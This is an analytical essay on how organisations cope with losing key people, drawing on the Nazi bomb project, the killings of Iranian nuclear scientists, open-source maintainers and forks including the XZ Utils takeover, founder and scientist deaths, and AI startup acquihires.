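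Harteck said twice that if they had worked on a larger scale, the British "Secret Service" would have killed them. He said this after the war, though, and nobody in the published extracts says that fear of assassination changed what they did. Diebner thought the Allies had been watching all along, but the Allies had struggled for years to learn anything.

### What removing Heisenberg could have changed

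From the middle of 1942, losing a brilliant physicist would probably have delayed a German bomb very little. A bomb needed either uranium from enormous separation plants or plutonium from a working reactor. Germany had neither the plants nor a working reactor, and another brilliant physicist would not have changed that.

Heisenberg was also less central than his enemies thought. The historian Mark Walker argued in Physics Today that Heisenberg and Goudsmit, who disagreed about much else after the war, both exaggerated Heisenberg's importance. This fit a common belief among scientists that progress comes from a few great minds. Some of the Americans who feared Heisenberg most had studied with him, and their respect for his physics may have led them to overestimate what he could do without factories. Oppenheimer may have been right in 1944 to call Heisenberg's position in German physics "essentially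 unique", but that didn't make Heisenberg essential to a project that lacked so much else.

Removing Heisenberg earlier might have mattered more, but it could have helped the German bomb project. In one account, published in The New York Review of Books, he persuaded officials that a bomb would be too big, expensive and uncertain for Germany in wartime. If so, killing him in 1941 could have left someone more enthusiastic to advise them. Gottstein rejects the idea that Heisenberg sabotaged the project, and says it ended because a bomb would have cost too much and arrived too late to win the war. In that case, a replacement would have had to report much the same thing, and killing Heisenberg would have made little difference.

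In 1993 Bethe said that the kidnapping might have made some sense when he and Weisskopf suggested it, but made none by 1944. He was judging the plan by what the Allies knew at each date. The kidnapping would probably have done nothing to hinder a German bomb at either date.

### The killings of Iranian scientists

Iran's program is a better test because the state put far more resources into it, for far longer. Its secret weapons effort, the Amad Plan, ran until 2003. Iran then scaled the work down and split it into open university research and a smaller covert part. Through its civilian program, it also kept learning to enrich uranium, which can be used in reactor fuel or, at higher levels of enrichment, in a bomb.

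Attacks killed four scientists or managers between January 2010 and January 2012. Tobey covers the first three deaths and a suspicious one in 2007 that may have been an accident. The fourth victim managed part of the Natanz enrichment site and bought equipment for it, according to Zero Day's *Going Nuclear*. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons effort since the Amad Plan.

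Israel killed many more scientists in the war of June 2025, most of them on the first night. An Associated Press report carried by UNB counted at least 14 that month. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* later identified 19 dead, including 11 on a list the Israeli army had published. The other eight names came from press reports, and the institute could not connect any of them to the weapons program. They included an antenna specialist, the wife of a man on the army's list, and an artificial intelligence researcher who may have died only because a building across the street exploded.

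More scientists died in the war that began in February 2026. *National Elites Day* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, commemorates scientists and academics killed in both wars, but there appears to be no reliable count of the nuclear scientists killed in the second. A count would have to exclude scientists in other fields, such as a 32-year-old missile researcher whose death PressTV also reported.

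| Period | Deaths | How certain the number is |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 | Possibly an accident |
| 2010 to 2012 | 4 | Well established |
| 2020 | 1 | Well established |
| June 2025 | 14 to 19 | Only 11 have a clear link to weapons work |
| 2026 | Unknown | No reliable total |

### Lost experience and trained successors

The argument that the 2025 killings did serious damage is based on the experience of the 11 scientists killed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan. Between them they knew about explosives, computer simulations and the measurements that weapons tests require. Fear of leaks may have meant that only a few people understood the latest work and how the parts fitted together. A younger physicist could read the reports and still repeat mistakes that the older scientists had corrected twenty years before.

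Killing the scientists together may also have done more harm to the program than killing the same number over a decade. If one of four people who know how to do a job dies, the other three can train a replacement, but nobody can if all four die in one night. The institute considers the six earlier deaths manageable for a similar reason, and expects recovery from the 2025 killings to take much longer. Israel also threatened a wider group of scientists, which could discourage recruits even if enough qualified people remain.

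The same list supports the opposite view. The 11 were 60 years old on average, so many would have retired within a decade, and ten of them had held university posts, where they could teach successors. Responsible Statecraft (2020) made this argument after Fakhrizadeh's death, citing two well-funded universities with links to the military, one of which gives many students scholarships from the Revolutionary Guards. The head of the university that lost five professors in 2025 said that filling the gap would take time but was possible. Another official claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, which may be true of physicists in general but not of people who have designed a weapon.

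In meetings in 2003, two senior Iranian scientists also urged their colleagues to document all the work so far and to keep good staff in related research. Both later died in attacks, one in 2010 and the other in 2025. The records should have made them easier to replace, but Israel took a large part of Iran's archive in 2018 and destroyed a copy of it in 2025. Price expected secret groups to avoid keeping records of this kind, which protected Iran against losing knowledge but also gave Israel more to steal.

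Tobey thinks killing scientists can delay a weapons program but not halt it, because hundreds of people matter to it. It is also hard to know whom the program will need next. Early on it may be a theorist, and later an engineer or a technician who can keep the machines running, so seniority is a poor guide. Tobey doubts that even Groves was irreplaceable, since the army could very likely have found another forceful manager.

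### Estimates of the delay

The strongest claim comes from Israel's ambassador to France, who told the Associated Press that the deaths in 2025 had set Iran back "quite a number of years". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outside analysts doubted that the killings would stop the program. The Washington Post reported that Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020 would change little. The Institute for Science and International Security expects a long recovery after 2025 but does not estimate its length, which is sensible because outsiders can see so little of the program.

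Estimates of how long a plant will take to recover can be badly wrong, even though analysts can photograph and count machinery. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment at a plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material used in reactors. British intelligence estimated that the plant would be useless for at least two years, then a day later that it would need more than a year to become fully effective again. Houghton reports that repairs were complete by April and that by the autumn the plant was preparing to produce as much as before. Estimates of lost expertise should have even wider margins of error, because nobody can inspect what a research team has forgotten.

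### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The killings coincided with other setbacks to Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz. In November 2011 an explosion at a missile site killed more than thirty Revolutionary Guards, including the general said to have designed Iran's missile program, although Iran called it an accident. Sanctions were also making equipment harder to buy. A 2015 agreement then limited enrichment for several years. No one can say how much of any slowdown before the agreement came from the four deaths.

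In 2025 Israel and the United States also bombed enrichment plants, laboratories and the headquarters of the weapons organization. An Iranian official cited in PressTV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) said the 2026 attacks damaged 44 scientific and higher-education centers. Because the attacks hit both people and facilities, surviving physicists may have no laboratory to work in, and the remaining laboratories may lack people who can run their experiments.

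Adding the separate delays together would not help, because a program does several jobs at once and has to wait for the slowest. Suppose that a country needs 12 months to make the material for a bomb and 18 months to finish the design. Killing the designers adds 12 months to the design, and bombing the plants adds 24 months to the material:

| What the attacker does | Material ready (months) | Design ready (months) | Bomb possible (months) |
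|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Kills designers | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Bombs plants | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Does both | 36 | 30 | 36 |

The killings alone would delay the program by a year, but they would add nothing to the delay caused by the bombing. They would add to it if the country rebuilt its plants faster than expected or had hidden enough material beforehand. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the 2025 war, and for months afterwards inspectors could not determine what had happened to it. If most of it survived, designing a weapon could take longer than obtaining the material, and the loss of the scientists' experience would matter more.

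Analysts also tend to judge the killings in Iran from 2010 to 2012 by enrichment, which is the wrong measure. Most of the dead were not centrifuge operators, and any damage to weapon design would not have appeared in the enrichment figures. Critics nonetheless say the killings failed because enrichment, which inspectors could track by counting centrifuges and uranium, kept growing. There may also have been little weapons work to delay. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its organized weapons program in 2003, so the killings could mainly have lengthened the time it would need if it ever decided to build a bomb.

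They may also have made that decision more likely. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring higher enrichment, which began in January 2021. The bill already existed, and Iran had been exceeding the limits of the 2015 agreement since mid-2019, about a year after the United States left it. The killing therefore probably hastened a step that many Iranian politicians already wanted. Attacks can also reduce what outsiders know. In 2011 the head of Iran's atomic energy agency suggested that international inspectors had helped the killers, and after the 2025 war Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

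Johnston's method for studying insurgent leaders, which compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, doesn't solve the problem. In November 2010 attackers killed one Iranian nuclear scientist and wounded another, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, on the same day. Abbasi-Davani became head of Iran's atomic energy agency the next year, and Israel killed him in 2025. But both men belonged to the same program, so the successful attack and the failed one have no separate outcomes to compare.

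It is even hard to say whether Iran lost experts or commanders, because six of the 11 men on the Israeli army's list had been senior managers in the weapons organization, and Fakhrizadeh had run it. Iran could fill their posts quickly, as it did after losing political leaders, and still lack the dead men's knowledge. A program that names new managers within a week may therefore look undamaged for years, until it attempts work that only their predecessors had done.

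## When open-source maintainers leave or are removed

The effects of losing experts are easier to study in open-source projects than in Iran's weapons program, because the code, most of the arguments about it, and a dated record of who changed what are public. Researchers have used these records to follow tens of thousands of projects that lost their main developers. Those developers presumably left for ordinary reasons, such as a new job or exhaustion, so this is evidence about the effects of a leader's absence, not of an enemy's attack.

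### What a fork can copy

A maintainer knows the code and controls the accounts through which the project reaches its users. The open-source license covers the code but not these accounts.

| What the maintainer controls | Can a fork take it? |
|---|---|
| The code and its history | Yes, under the license |
| The right to merge (accept) changes | Only in the fork's own copy |
| The project's name and logo | Often not, because they may be trademarks |
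| The website and domain name | No |
| Release keys, which prove that a new version is genuine | No |
| The account on a package index, a catalog from which other software downloads components | No |

The package index can be a serious obstacle to moving users to a fork. Developers usually set up their software to download components by name. If a component's maintainer disappears, that software keeps downloading the last version under the old name, and each developer has to switch to the fork separately.

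### How a fork replaces a project

*How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner) distinguishes two kinds of fork on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Developers make social forks to prepare improvements for the original project. A hard fork splits off as a separate project, and only a hard fork can take over from the original.

Few forks attract much attention. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) examined 104 popular projects that had stopped, half of which had at least 400 forks. For each project, it identified the fork with the most stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. For three-quarters of the projects, that fork had at most 13 stars. Two forks had over a thousand, and Google had made one of them.

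After developers copy a project's code to start a fork, they need a new name for it. Finding one is easy apart from the legal checks, but the fork starts without the old name's reputation.

Winning contributors is much harder. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, studied three forks that began after companies put their software under more restrictive licenses:

| Original and fork | Contributors who had worked on the original | Who did most of the work |
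|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch | 9 | Amazon employees |
| Terraform, OpenTofu | None | Employees of one small company, Spacelift |
| Redis, Valkey | 18 | 29 people at 10 companies |

More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto supporting what became OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform. In its first year, 31 people made five or more contributions. The project still survived that year without anyone who had worked on Terraform, so paid programmers can learn unfamiliar code.

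Users have to move too, which means installing the fork and checking that everything still works. A large company can do some of this work for them, as Amazon does by selling Valkey as a service. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports more than 100 million downloads of one packaged version, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller.

A volunteer can maintain a small fork part-time, but a large one needs money. Foster counts about 18 projects that companies have moved to non-open licenses since 2018. Five of these changes led to lasting forks, all backed by Amazon or the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

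Reviving a project in place avoids the problems of moving, but usually requires the old maintainer's help. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* found five stopped projects whose owners had ignored or not accepted offers from volunteers. Two other owners handed over their projects, but the new maintainers did very little. The study also followed 348 projects that had almost stopped. The next year, 182 stopped completely and 35 showed signs of recovery, 14 of them after attracting new core developers.

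### Truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without the knowledge to continue. Researchers usually estimate it from who wrote the code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a widely used method:

1. Identify the experts on each file.
2. Remove the developer who is an expert on the most files.
3. Repeat until more than half of the files have no expert. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

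An invented tool for running AI models has seven files:

| File | Experts |
|---|---|
| Model loader | Ana |
| Memory management | Ana |
| File format | Ana |
| Graphics-card support | Ana, Ben |
| Web interface | Ben |
| Installer | Ben |
| Tests | Chloe |

If Ana leaves, three of the seven files have no expert, which is less than half. If Ben leaves as well, six have none, so the truck factor is 2. It would be 1 if Ben had never learned the graphics-card code, because Ana's departure alone would then leave four files without an expert.

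The truck factor measures knowledge of the code and leaves out control of the publishing accounts, so Chloe hardly affects it. But if only she can publish releases, losing her would stop new versions from reaching users, however well Ana and Ben know the code.

Most projects have a very low truck factor. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, found a truck factor of 1 in 57 percent of 1,932 popular projects, and of 2 in another 25 percent. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the fewest people who together made half of a project's commits (recorded changes), and by that measure 96 percent of 189.9 million projects depend on one person. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 84 percent of all the projects have only one developer, and many of those must be homework or personal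 experiments. But among projects with several developers, about 78 percent still depend on one.

Both measures assume that people understand the code they submit, which is less safe now that AI writes so much of it.

### How many projects recover

Avelino and colleagues estimated each project's truck factor once a year. They counted a project as abandoned when all its core developers had left, and as surviving if somebody new later became a core developer. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on many more projects and got very different results:

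| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Selection | The most popular in six programming languages | At least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Share of those that survived | 41% | 27% |
| Age of survivors when they lost them | Younger than the rest | Older than the rest |

Popularity probably explains some of the gap, and so does Avelino and colleagues' definition of leaving. They counted a developer as having left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. If a project's only developer quits and nobody commits again, the most recent commit is that developer's own, so the project never counts as abandoned. Suppose ten projects lose their only developers. Five get no more commits, and two of the other five find a new core developer. The survival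 rate is 20 percent, but this definition would leave out the first five projects and give 40 percent. Nourry and colleagues appear to count projects with no further commits as abandoned, so their 27 percent is the better estimate for ordinary projects.

The silent projects might also explain the disagreement about age. Many small projects lose their developer in the first year, before anyone else depends on them, and including these projects would make the survivors look old by comparison.

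Neither study shows how much damage the departures did. A developer may leave because the project is already failing, the same selection bias that affects studies of militant groups. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, the most common reason projects stopped was a stronger competitor, and the developers of 17 projects considered their work finished. Some of the departures were only breaks. Avelino and colleagues found that their one-year rule would have wrongly classed 18 percent of core developers as gone at some point.

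One new core developer was enough for 86 percent of the projects that survived, and nearly two-thirds of these projects found somebody within a year. In about half of them, all the new core developers had contributed before. Of the 33 new core developers who answered a survey, 17 said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and twelve credited friendly and active owners or members. Seven said they lacked time, and five had trouble getting access to the main repository, where the official code is kept. The survey did not include people who tried to take over and failed, and access may have been a bigger problem for them.

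An abandoned project that revives may decline again. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, examined 750 scientific projects that had seemed abandoned and then showed new activity. About 28 percent recovered durably, while 32 percent recovered and declined again. A new contributor took over 48 of the projects, and only ten of those recovered durably. The sample excludes projects that never showed new activity, so the recovery rate for all abandoned projects must be lower.

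Nearly all of this evidence predates AI agents that can do a day's programming by themselves. With their help, a newcomer can now understand or rewrite an abandoned program much faster, so more projects should be recoverable, although an agent can't supply a missing password. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) argues that coordination then becomes scarcer than code, because somebody still has to decide which problems matter and which changes to accept.

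### Four changes of control

Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, had the final say over it until July 2018, when he stepped down after a bitter argument about a new feature. He named no successor. The other core developers debated several systems of government, voted in December for an elected council of five, and filled its seats by February, with van Rossum winning one. Python already had dozens of people who could merge changes, and a nonprofit foundation owned the name. Van Rossum also remained available, so the project kept his knowledge.

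In 2010 many of the developers of OpenOffice.org, a free office suite, distrusted its new owner, Oracle, and started a fork called LibreOffice. Oracle kept the OpenOffice name. Linux distributors soon made LibreOffice their standard office suite, which moved many users at once. Oracle gave OpenOffice to a foundation in 2011, and by 2016 so few developers remained that its managers discussed closing it. People were still downloading it in large numbers because they knew the name.

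The developers of Valkey, a fork of the widely used database Redis, moved faster. Redis had already survived its founder's departure in 2020. On March 20, 2024, the company that owned Redis dropped its open-source license, and the Linux Foundation announced the fork eight days later, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. Foster found that over the previous year a dozen regular contributors from other companies had made 54 percent of the commits to Redis, compared with 28 percent from the owner's regular contributors. These outside contributors already knew the code, and their employers needed it. None of them contributed regularly to Redis in the six months after the license change.

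Redis survived as well. The company went back to an open-source license in 2025, and the founder returned as a major contributor. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months. Amazon and Google, which both contribute to Valkey, are RedMonk clients. *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026) concludes from eight years of such disputes that a fork lets users leave a project only if the arrangements for contributors and trademarks allow it.

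The takeover of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, shows how an attacker can gain control of a project by offering help to a tired maintainer. One unpaid volunteer had maintained the tool for years. In 2022, several little-known accounts complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful improvements since 2021, and the volunteer gave this person the right to merge changes and later to publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its makers access to many servers. An engineer found the backdoor about a month later, before it had reached most Linux users, because he noticed that logins were taking half a second too long.

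Jia Tan, an active contributor who stepped in when the maintainer was short of time, looked much like the successors in Avelino and colleagues' survey. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), an interview study of companies that use open-source software, warns that attackers can exploit the gap left by an exhausted maintainer. A fork would have been safer in one respect, because users would have had to choose it, whereas an official successor inherits users' trust and can reach them through automatic updates.

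After the discovery, GitHub suspended the original maintainer's account along with Jia Tan's. The maintainer had his own website and a copy of the code, so he could keep working, and he published a clean version that May.

Open-source projects rarely expel maintainers under outside pressure. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen maintainers with Russian connections, citing legal requirements, and kept releasing new versions on its usual schedule. This is weak evidence about the effect of losing central figures, because most of those removed looked after small parts of a project with thousands of contributors.

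### Open AI tools

In August 2022 an anonymous developer released Stable Diffusion web UI, a program for generating images on a home computer. By July 2024 it had 136,000 stars on GitHub, but development then slowed. Another developer had already started a fork called Forge, at first intending to send improvements back to the original. In August 2024 Forge added support for Flux, a new image model that the original could not run. Haoming02, who now maintains a fork of Forge, writes in *Stable Diffusion WebUI Forge* that Forge's author later "became too busy".

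The code survived both times, but users had to find and switch to the new version. Many could also switch to ComfyUI, a separate program that appeared in January 2023. Its creator and core developers had set up an organization around it by June 2024. Under Avelino and colleagues' method, ComfyUI would not count as a continuation of another project, even though it does the same job for people generating images. Judging only by whether a project survives can therefore overstate what its users lose when it ends.

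The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, is harder to replace because many other tools are built on it. Its founder wrote the first version in an evening in March 2023. Willison (2026) writes in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that the founder's influence on the field is hard to overstate. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the project was still publishing new versions in late November. Having an employer should reduce the risk that the team runs out of money or energy. The move doesn't show whether llama.cpp could do without them, because they moved together and the work continued.

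Less prominent tools can disappear more completely. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* reports an AI engineer's account of a program for labeling training data that nobody maintained after its developer graduated. Anyone could still copy the code, but the software it depended on had changed, and eventually the program could be installed only with a list of component versions that the engineer happened to have saved. Tools for running AI models can fall behind even sooner, because new models often need new code. An abandoned tool may run old models for years but not the latest ones.

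### Skill, trust and money

Critics dispute the idea that forking makes a project almost impossible to stop, arguing that a fork preserves code better than it preserves skill, trust or funding. The 104 stopped projects support this argument, since a typical one had hundreds of copies but no widely noticed successor. *Invisible Labor* (2025), a study of why long-term contributors leave, emphasizes work such as communication and team building, which are skills a newcomer can't learn by reading the code.

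But skill seems easier to replace than the critics suggest, at least when companies need the software. OpenTofu's developers started with none of Terraform's contributors, and most of the projects that survived in Avelino and colleagues' study needed only one new person to revive them. Trust takes longer to rebuild, and XZ Utils shows why users should not trust a new maintainer too quickly. Money may matter most, because it pays people to learn the skills and stay long enough to earn trust.

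A project is therefore most likely to outlast its maintainers if other people depend on it, have the time or money to maintain it, and can take over its accounts or move its users. Companies that build on llama.cpp have a reason to pay for its upkeep. A hobbyist's image generator may have far more users than a successful business tool but still depend on one person's free time.

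## When founders and key researchers leave

A company can pay someone to replace its founder, which a hobbyist's project usually can't do. It is hard to tell from ordinary departures whether the replacement works, because people often leave when things are already going badly. The most useful studies therefore look at people who died or whom a government dismissed for their ancestry or politics.

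### Founders who died

In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), the economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 founders. They used tax records of 73,000 Norwegian firms started between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone who initially owned at least 10 percent of a firm as a founder, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* They compared how each firm changed after a founder died with how other startups changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for the fact that many young firms fail anyway.

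Small startups that lost a founder became less likely to survive. Larger ones mostly survived, but their sales were about 60 percent lower on average than they would otherwise have been. The loss also reduced a firm's chance of reaching the top tenth in sales or employment by about 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the average firm's chance.

Becker and Hvide also compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with those of hired ones, since any sudden change at the top might be disruptive. The damage was much greater when a founder died. The transfer of the founder's shares to heirs, who may not know the business, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the death of a founder who had only supplied money did less harm.

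An earlier draft, Becker and Hvide's *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), covered 205 majority owners and matched each owner's firm with a similar one started in the same year. A founder's death reduced survival by about 25 percent and doubled the chance of bankruptcy, so heirs were not simply closing healthy businesses. The firms showed no sign of recovery four or five years later. The damage was greater in industries that, like AI, have well-educated founders and high research spending.

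The draft found no effect among the largest fifth of firms, those with more than eight employees. The 2022 study found damage among larger startups, and it deserves more weight because it covers seven times as many deaths. But most of these firms are tiny, so the results may not apply to a company with hundreds of staff. The draft cites an older study of 53 publicly traded American firms, in which share prices tended to rise when a founder serving as chief executive died.

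Startups struggle to replace early employees as well as founders. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (2023), Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues found that the death of an employee who had joined an American startup in its first year left the firm with fewer jobs and less revenue for at least ten years. The death of a later hire did only slight, temporary damage.

### Scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied how the sudden deaths of 112 eminent American life scientists affected their coauthors. It compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived. The sample contained 5,267 pairs of an eminent scientist and a coauthor.

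After the star died, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal influence, fell by 5 to 8 percent. The drop became clear only after three or four years, and output never recovered. Among the quarter of coauthors whose research was closest to the star's, it fell by 12.2 percent. Coauthors at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Coauthors lost more output when the star was heavily cited, but no more when the star was especially well funded. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that output fell mainly because coauthors lost the star's ideas, rather than access to money, though they could not rule out that losing the star's influence over journals also contributed.

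These results might suggest that a whole field slows when a leading scientist dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this with 452 deaths, about half of them after a long illness. They compared 3,076 narrow fields in which the dead scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose stars had lived:

| Who wrote the articles | Change in number of articles after the death |
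|---|---|
| The star's former coauthors | 20.7% fewer |
| Everyone else | 8.6% more |
| Both together | 5.2% more (not statistically significant) |

The large fall among coauthors has little effect on the total because they had written only about 11 percent of the articles:

0.11 × (-20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 ≈ +5.4 percent

This is close to the estimated rise of 5.2 percent, which has a 95 percent interval from a fall of less than 1 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. A large slowdown is therefore unlikely, although these counts exclude the star's own papers, which the field also lost.

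Most of the increase came from scientists who had worked in other fields. Their articles drew on different earlier research and were especially likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. Fewer outsiders entered when the remaining coauthors worked closely together or had influence over grants and journals.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Training the largest AI models is similar, since an outsider with a better idea may not have the computers to try it. Writing software for running models is closer to the work of the small laboratories that Azoulay's team studied.

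### Scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university scientists. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 13.6 percent of physicists, 13.1 percent of chemists and 18.3 percent of mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2008) uses this difference to compare the scientists who remained, with data on all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

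Scientists who lost colleagues in their own department did not become less productive, even if the colleagues had the same specialty. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Only the loss of coauthors from the previous four years had this effect. These estimates come from a draft, but like the American results, they suggest that working together on a problem matters more than working in the same building.

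Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, looked at total output instead. Losing 10 percent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted, while losing 10 percent of physical capital to wartime bombing reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output recovered. The damage was much greater when the dismissed scientists were among the best. Their colleagues may have worked as well as before, but the universities lost the work the dismissed scientists would have done there.

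Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares the specialties of chemists who fled to the United States with those of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers. Patenting remained high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). A count of German publications would show a serious loss but miss much of what these scientists achieved abroad.

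When an important person leaves, the organization can decline, the work can continue elsewhere, or the whole field can slow. The first two often happen together.

### AI startups that lost their teams to larger companies

Since 2024, several large companies have acquihired AI startups. They typically hire a startup's founders and many of its researchers, and pay to license its technology. The rest of the startup remains a separate company, at least at first.

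| Startup | Who left | What remained | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (March 2024) | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff, to Microsoft | The Pi chatbot and its models | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Adept (June 2024) | The chief executive, other founders and about two-thirds of staff, to Amazon | A small team working on products | Little public activity |
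| Character.AI (August 2024) | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff, to Google | A popular chatbot service and most of the staff | Bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| Windsurf (July 2025) | The chief executive, another founder and about 40 staff, to Google | A coding tool, its customers and over 200 staff | Another startup bought it within days |

Inflection had trained models to compete with the best. It hired a new chief executive and released another version of its models that October, but stopped trying to keep up with the leading laboratories. The people who left went on to build models at Microsoft, which released the first in August 2025. Adept had been developing AI that operates other software. In March 2025, its former staff helped Amazon release an agent that uses websites.

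Character.AI kept its service running but stopped building large language models from scratch. Google paid $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal, according to Siegler's *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (2026). In September 2026, Disney hired Character.AI's later chief executive, who took many of the technical staff along. The next month, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million.

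Siegler sees the bankruptcy as a sign of how badly these deals turn out, but the founders had been gone for more than two years by then. In the meantime, families had sued Character.AI over harm to their children, and the company had barred minors from open-ended chats. The second group may also have left because the company was already failing.

Losing its founders ended Windsurf as an independent company, but its product survived because Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought the product, the brand and the rest of the company three days after Google's deal. Cognition kept developing the tool, while Google used its new staff to build a competing one, which it released that November, giving programmers two products to choose from.

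SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes another offer, for a company that builds simulated environments for training AI. Such deals can also disappoint the larger company. In Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026), a Meta spokesperson says its arrangement with an AI security startup "didn't work out as planned". Staff also leave large companies to start new ones. Google's former chief scientist raised $1.2 billion for a company founded with other senior people from Google, according to a news feed, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. It is too early to know what Google lost when they left.

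### Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

Stability AI became famous in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. It was based on research from a German university, and several of the researchers later joined the company. By March 2024 they had left, and the chief executive resigned that month. Stability AI was also reportedly struggling to pay for its computers.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in June, and users mocked its distorted pictures of people. In August the departed researchers launched a company, Black Forest Labs, and released Flux, the image model that led many people to switch from Stable Diffusion web UI to Forge. Stability AI found new investors, published an improved model in October, and later made deals with music, advertising and games companies. It survived but lost its lead in open-weight image models to its former researchers.

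Users of open models got a better one, Flux, only about five months after the researchers left. Much of that time may have gone into training it, so the move itself could have caused very little delay. The case shows that a small team can rebuild quickly when it stays together, raises money and already knows how to do the work. We can't tell from it what would have happened if the researchers had stopped working.

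### A change of leadership at Qwen

Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, develops Qwen, a widely used family of models, many of them open-weight. Qwen's head left in March 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026), the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business took over temporarily. The researcher who led pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, also took charge of coding and of post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to be useful. That September, Alibaba put this researcher, who had worked on several generations of Qwen, in charge of its language models.

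The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* describes several reorganizations earlier in the year. These could have slowed the work even if nobody had left, and may also have caused the departure. 杨 (2026), in *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职*, attributes the departure to a dispute about splitting up the team. But the article also repeats a rumor that Alibaba's chief scientist had resigned, which the company denied, according to TMTPost's *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*.

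In November Alibaba also denied that the head of post-training had left and said it would sue the publisher that had reported the departure, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). It can be hard for outsiders to learn who has left, and harder to learn how much a departure mattered.

Alibaba had a successor who knew the models, and it still had the computers and the rest of the team, so Qwen was unlikely to stop, though it could have improved more slowly than under its former head. Some of the work may also continue elsewhere. China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a former member of the team founded a new company.

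### The failed removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI's president resigned in protest. Within three days Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its technology, offered both men jobs leading a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Altman returned as chief executive about five days after his dismissal, and most of the board members who had voted against him left.

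The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay. Loyalty was probably only part of why employees were willing to leave, because they were also about to sell shares at a price that his departure put at risk. Microsoft's offer to hire them mattered too, since people are more willing to leave together if they have a well-funded laboratory to go to. If they had left, OpenAI might have collapsed while much of its work continued at Microsoft.

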